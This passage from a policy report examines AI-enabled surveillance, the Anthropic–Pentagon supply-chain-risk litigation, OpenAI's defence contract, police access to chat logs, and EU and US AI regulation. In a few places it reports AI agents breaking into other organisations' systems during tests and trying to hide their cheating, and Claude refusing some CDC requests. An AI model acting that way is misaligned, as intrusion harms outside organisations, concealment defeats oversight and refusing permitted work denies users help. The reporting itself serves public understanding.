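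Linking records may matter even more than reading them. The benefits claimant's file contains her diagnosis. A data broker sells her phone's location history under a device number, and she complains about her landlord online under a false name. A model could connect the three through her address, her daily routine and her writing style, and summarise her life in a paragraph. Fable 5.2's success at identifying who wrote anonymous reviews suggests that writing style alone will sometimes be enough to identify someone.

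The number of mistakes grows with the number of people whose records a model processes. If a model wrongly matched the records of 1% of ten million people, 100,000 would have somebody else's history attached to their names. An official who reads only a fluent summary would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

### What officials can buy without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or read someone's email. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police also generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company.

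But data brokers sell similar location histories from phone apps and advertising. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data that anyone can buy. A report for the director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, warned that such data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information agencies once got only by targeting a person. The House voted in April 2024 to make agencies get a court order before buying such data, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

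The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share files about citizens and permanent residents. It has broad exceptions, including one for any "routine use" that an agency has announced in advance. None of these rules depends on how thoroughly an agency can analyse the data it holds, which mattered less when agencies had to pay people to read it.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its rules for these customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*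 (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, describes these facts as undisputed.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition, so the two sides were disputing a promise that only the Pentagon could check. Anthropic could not see what military staff typed or how they used the answers. The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring system could not block anything.

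In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

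Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

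Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

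### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
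| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside, and wider bans blocked | Designation stands |

Lin had already suspended the measures in March. In August she found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

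The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic cannot turn off a model on the Pentagon's systems, but it decides how each new version will behave, and Katsas reasoned that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

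That reasoning would apply to any AI supplier, since they all shape their models through training. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before approving it, according to Lin, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of an unwelcome surprise. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

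Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

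For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's systems. Civilian agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for unrelated work. Anthropic and the government have kept working together on Mythos, which Lin took as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract still allows use for "all lawful purposes".

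The first version banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording, under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

| Term, as OpenAI describes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Monitoring with some constraint, however loose |
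| No intentional domestic surveillance | Americans' data that turns up in a search aimed at foreigners |
| No deliberate tracking of "U.S. persons or nationals", including with bought data | Foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA | A later agreement that lets them in |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to qualifiers such as "intentionally" because intelligence agencies have long described much of their collection of Americans' messages as incidental. The published extracts also do not define "surveillance", so it is unclear whether the term covers officials asking a model to search records they already hold.

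The ban on using purchased data to track Americans is still a gain, and it appears to go further than the law. The Pentagon accepted it three days after blacklisting Anthropic, which weakens the argument that the military cannot work with a supplier that sets its own limits. The Pentagon could reply that it reads the ban as a restatement of existing law, because the clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws".

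OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. These safeguards should help with obvious violations, such as a request to track a named American. They would help less if an analyst uploaded a list of device numbers without saying whose they were. OpenAI has not described any outside audit. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

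OpenAI also says that its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today". The published extracts name those laws but contain no sentence that fixes them in their current form. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had accepted "safety theater". His company, Anthropic, was a competitor that had just lost the business, and OpenAI had urged the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

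The September ruling could be used against OpenAI, which runs live classifiers on military traffic and so has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had. Under Katsas's reading, OpenAI's good intentions would not protect it if a future secretary decided that this power was a risk.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The government argues that it is more accountable than an AI company, because voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and judges can enforce it, while nobody elects the company's head. On this view, if Anthropic can rule out a lawful use that its executives distrust, another supplier could refuse to help with border control or with defending an ally it dislikes. Katsas wrote that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc,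 2026).

Soldiers also have to know that their tools will work. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be absurd with a missile on its way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, although Anthropic helped fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates this kind of uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

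Those who side with Anthropic answer that "lawful" is a poor limit when the law is out of date. Privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to read everyone's records. Congress has not forbidden the military to profile the population from bought data, but it has never voted to allow it either. A clause permitting all lawful uses lets the executive exploit every such gap, and the executive's own lawyers decide, often in secret, where the gaps are. If a profiling programme stays secret, people cannot challenge their profiles in court and voters cannot punish the government for it.

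When a supplier refuses, the decision still rests with the government, which can buy from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that builds a model may also know better than its customer where the model fails.

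The disagreement is about what should happen until Congress acts. One supplier's refusal does little to protect the public, since a competitor can take the contract the same week. Punishing the supplier for refusing has a wider effect, because it discourages the competitor from asking for any limits.

### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

In a memo on 9 January 2026, before the argument with Anthropic became public, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. OpenAI's agreement shows that officials will still accept some additional wording.

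In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause. It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and stopped suppliers from citing their own policies to refuse work. The draft would also have barred suppliers from training models on government data. So it would have protected residents' files from the developer while removing a limit on what officials could do with them. The clause was still a proposal when the agency stopped taking comments in April.

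### When police ask for chats

Police can also ask a developer for what people have typed. Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal agents investigating a child abuse website had got a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, the first known US warrant of its kind. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had written, and the agents asked OpenAI to identify the account behind them.

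OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before it hands over the content of chats. A subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge, may be enough to obtain a name or payment details. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests and disclosed data from 132 accounts. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then, so later totals are probably higher. Companies are allowed to publish the number of secret national security demands only in broad ranges.

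These figures count requests and accounts, not the number of people or pages involved. One account could contain years of questions about a user's health, marriage and debts, along with letters about other people. Chats with an AI model also lack the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them.

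A warrant for a named suspect's account is at least limited to that account. Investigators could instead ask a developer to identify everyone who had typed a particular question, as they have already done with Google searches, and most of the people identified would be innocent. A developer can hand over only the data it has kept, so keeping data longer to help catch attackers also increases how much police can obtain.

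### When companies report their users

Developers also report to the authorities without a government request. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. That was roughly a thousand times the number of government requests it had received in the previous six months.

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether to report possible violence to police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff could refer a user to police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, it had banned the account of a user in Canada over violent content. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had considered telling police but decided the case fell short of the threshold. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge,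 British Columbia, and OpenAI then promised to refer more cases.

A lower threshold would catch more such people, but it would also send officers to the homes of novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. No judge reviews the decision first, and the reviewer who makes it may have only a few paragraphs of text and know nothing about the person who wrote them.

Threat reports, in which a developer describes how attackers have misused its models, usually leave out names when published. The material behind them can include email and internet addresses, payment details and whole conversations, and some of it belongs to victims. A criminal used Claude to sort files stolen from hospitals, for example, and the records of that misuse may have contained patients' details. Some of the requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to Claude also contained personal details.

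Anthropic has not said which of these details officials get when it shows them a report before publication. The 2015 information-sharing law has a rule on removing unrelated personal information. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also stops email and messaging services from volunteering customers' messages to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or to protect the service itself. It is not settled how far the act covers today's chatbots, which appeared decades later.

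Oversight is strongest for warrants, which a judge must approve. For voluntary reports, it depends mostly on the company's own policy and on inspectors inside the agencies that receive the data. Congress set up a separate body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to check how counterterrorism programmes affect Americans' rights. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, which left it without the quorum it needs for most of its work.

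## Do binding laws give more assurance than voluntary agreements?

Binding laws can give more assurance than voluntary agreements because officials can demand information that a company would rather withhold and punish it for refusing. In practice, the assurance depends on whether the law covers the risky activity and whether the regulator has the staff to enforce it. The European Union has had strong powers over frontier models since August 2026, but by early December the first big test of those powers had not gone beyond written questions. American states mostly require disclosure, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

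| | Voluntary US arrangements | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies that choose to join | Any developer that puts one of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Who can compel access? | Nobody, formally | The European Commission | The law gives officials no right to test a model |
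| What must developers disclose? | Whatever they agree to, mostly in private | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to regulators | Safety plans, to the public, and critical incidents, to the state |
| What happens after a breach? | No set penalty | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| How fast can the rule change? | Days or weeks | Years for the Act itself, less for its technical details | Months at least, through a new bill |

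### What the EU requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers foreseeable harm to public security and fundamental rights. A model that can break into hospitals clearly fits. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so a model that exposed personal data on a large scale might fit too.

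Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and give both the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. "Adequate" is vague enough that a company might think its security qualifies if it can stop criminals but not foreign intelligence services, and nobody has yet tested that interpretation in court.

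A code of practice explains some of the law's requirements in more detail. Developers who sign it must write a safety and security framework before releasing a model and update it after incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused in 2025, but it has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

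Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in July that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). But developers do this evaluation themselves and do not need a licence from the Commission. In this respect CAISI's voluntary agreements give more assurance than the Act, because government staff often test models before release.

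The Act gives officials much more power when a developer is uncooperative. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require changes. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

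The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers. Before they took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU also plans to expand its own capacity to test models, especially for cybersecurity, but does not expect this to be ready until 2027. Britain's AISI is better staffed but cannot require developers to provide a model.

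### The first test of the Act

In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). It asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and what access they give outside evaluators. It also asked whether developers act on the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance company. The Commission could learn from the answers some of what is missing from the public record on American developers' promises, but it has not promised to publish them.

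By October the Commission was looking more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is a modest example of what binding law adds, since an American official who found a voluntary answer inadequate could only ask again or threaten to use an unrelated power.

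On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

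The companies may have a good defence. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so it may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act.

However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", not only from its release or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks stronger for Anthropic because some of its incidents involved models it has sold to customers, though the exemption might still apply if the tests took place before the models' release.

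If the exemption covers these tests, the Act does not apply to the stage of development at which the largest known incident happened. The voluntary White House accord would then go further than EU law in one respect, because its signatories promised to monitor their models during training.

### Data protection law and trained models

The benefits claimant whose letter a developer has stored gets little protection from the AI Act and much more from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If an intruder gets the letter, the organisation responsible for it normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the claimant if the risk to her is high. No American arrangement for testing frontier models includes a similar commitment.

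The GDPR also applies to training. A company needs one of six lawful bases to use information about identifiable people. Consent is the best known, but a developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned in them, so most developers rely on "legitimate interests" instead. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to test such a claim:

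1. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a better assistant.
2. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest.
3. People's rights must not outweigh the interest.

Suppose a developer wanted to train on real benefit claims. Improving the model would pass the first step, but invented claims might work nearly as well, so the developer could fail the second. The claims also contain medical details, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the developer would need a further justification, such as the claimant's explicit consent.

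People can also ask a company to correct or erase their data. This is easy in a database, where a clerk can change one entry, but a trained model has no such entry. Any information about a person is spread across billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned.

The developer has three main options, none of them very good. Retraining the model without her data would remove it, but could cost as much as the original training. "Unlearning" methods adjust the weights to suppress a particular fact, but researchers have sometimes recovered the suppressed facts. A filter that blocks her name in the model's answers is cheap, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone running an open-weight or stolen copy can remove the filter.

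Correcting information can be even harder than erasing it, because the model may have made it up, leaving no source to correct. In March 2025, for example, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children.

Some developers might avoid these duties by showing that their model contains no personal data. The Data Protection Board accepts this argument only if the chance of extracting anyone's data is insignificant. The low extraction rates that Luo and colleagues found would help a developer make this argument, but only for small models.

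### What regulators have decided

| Case | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, December 2024 | €15 million fine, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate lawful basis | A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 |
| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek's app had already left Italian app stores |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, February 2025 | New downloads suspended | Downloads resumed in April, after changes |
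| Italy and Luka, maker of the Replika chatbot, April 2025 | €5 million fine, partly for lacking a lawful basis | Regulator opened a further inquiry into training |
| Germany and Meta, May 2025 | Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta training on public posts | Meta went ahead |

In the South Korean case, the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in China without the users' consent. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts began investigating OpenAI in 2023. In February 2025 the federal commissioner also opened a case against X over whether it had lawfully used Canadians' posts to train its model Grok.

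These decisions leave open whether training on public web data is lawful. The Cologne court accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interests at an early stage of the case, while Italy's regulator rejected OpenAI's approach and then lost in court. Enforcement can also be slow. The Italian regulator first blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI 21 months later, and a court overturned the fine 15 months after that.

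But the 2023 block itself brought changes quickly. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy within about a month, after adding privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek also led to changes in a little over two months. For a company that wants to keep its users, losing access to a country may matter more than a fine it can appeal for years.

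The rules may also become looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR to state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applies to governments' national security work, so a European intelligence agency that used a model to search location data it had bought would be bound mainly by its own country's laws.

### California and New York

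California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must also report the most serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*).

State laws generally require developers to report an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under California's law, a developer might not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone used them to hurt people. The law makes an exception to the harm requirement when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. That exception might have covered OpenAI's agents, which tried to hide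 their cheating, but a lawyer could argue either side.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought it much closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

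Both laws fit what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. California goes further by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the group had misread ambiguous wording. Under a voluntary system the dispute would have ended there, but California's attorney general can take it to court. The law's weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

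Neither law does much to protect privacy. Both concentrate on catastrophes, which California defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of a million people's chats would probably not qualify. Other state laws require companies to notify people of data breaches, but the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR.

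### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models? | What it adds to voluntary testing |
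|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Mandatory outside checks, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A licence, so a developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government staff working inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability when a model harms outsiders in ways its developer did not intend |

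The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and could let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself." President Trump had told AI companies to police themselves less than two months earlier.

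Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, but the July version shows how Congress could make emergency powers fairer. The commerce secretary could have suspended a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a first suspension order would have lasted at most 45 days. The secretary would have had to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Breaking an order could have cost up to $10 million a day, according to Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

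Anthropic got almost none of these protections when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might still have used export controls by citing a different reason, such as the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use the model.

That version would have covered thefts better than California's law, because it would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to their model weights, even if no one was harmed. But unlike the new version, it would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports.

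Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite part of the draft.

Any of these bills could take a long time to become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed also lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

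### Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

Developers have kept some important voluntary commitments. They have given CAISI unreleased models for testing and fixed weaknesses that the testers found. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 White House commitments, the six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that joined the commitments later tended to score lower. This fits the idea that voluntary commitments work best for companies that already take the problem seriously, rather than for those a government most needs to reach.

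The scores are weak evidence of what companies did, because seven of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include criteria for whether they have been kept, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

Developers have dropped other promises or been accused of breaking them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised governments to be open about how they assess dangerous models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise, which Google denied. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It said that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried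 on. That may be true, but it is also a good argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They were right about the gaps in disclosure, but audits could fill many of them without the government setting every standard itself.

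### The case against compulsion

Laws are slow to take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. EU lawmakers have already postponed other parts, including the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and AISI's estimates suggest that models' cyber abilities double several times in that period.

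Congress could partly solve this by setting the duties in law and leaving the technical details to officials. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the main rules. But it didn't let them lower the computing threshold for coverage, only raise it, so the rules might not have covered a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Voluntary rules can change much faster, but that makes them less reliable. Britain, for example, lost its early access to new models because of a request from Washington.

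A second objection is that governments do not know enough to write good tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports compulsory checks by licensed private organisations because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to develop them quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such organisations, wants them to compete, according to Capitol Releases. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the organisations that are most lenient with their clients.

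The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. With its small budget, CAISI could delay safe models or approve models without proper scrutiny.

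Binding laws could also make companies less candid. Engineers who now show CAISI an unfinished safeguard might wait for a lawyer's approval if the same agency could fine their employer. The industry group NetChoice warns that compulsory audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Allowing companies to redact published reports, as the July FRONTIER Act did, would address most of that concern. To keep companies candid, Congress could separate voluntary testing from enforcement and promise not to punish a company for weaknesses it reports promptly, though it would still need a penalty for hiding them.

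Some companies might leave a market rather than comply with its laws. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. If a developer did the same with its best model for finding software flaws, a hospital in Lyon would lose a useful defence, while attackers elsewhere could still use the model against the hospital. Virkkunen has said Europeans must have access to models with strong cyber abilities, so the Commission is aware of the problem.

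OpenAI's quick return to Italy in 2023 suggests that developers will accept considerable regulation to keep a large market. A small country has less bargaining power, and its regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule if the developer could easily leave. Relying on voluntary access does not remove the risk of losing a model. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June, although no European regulator was involved.
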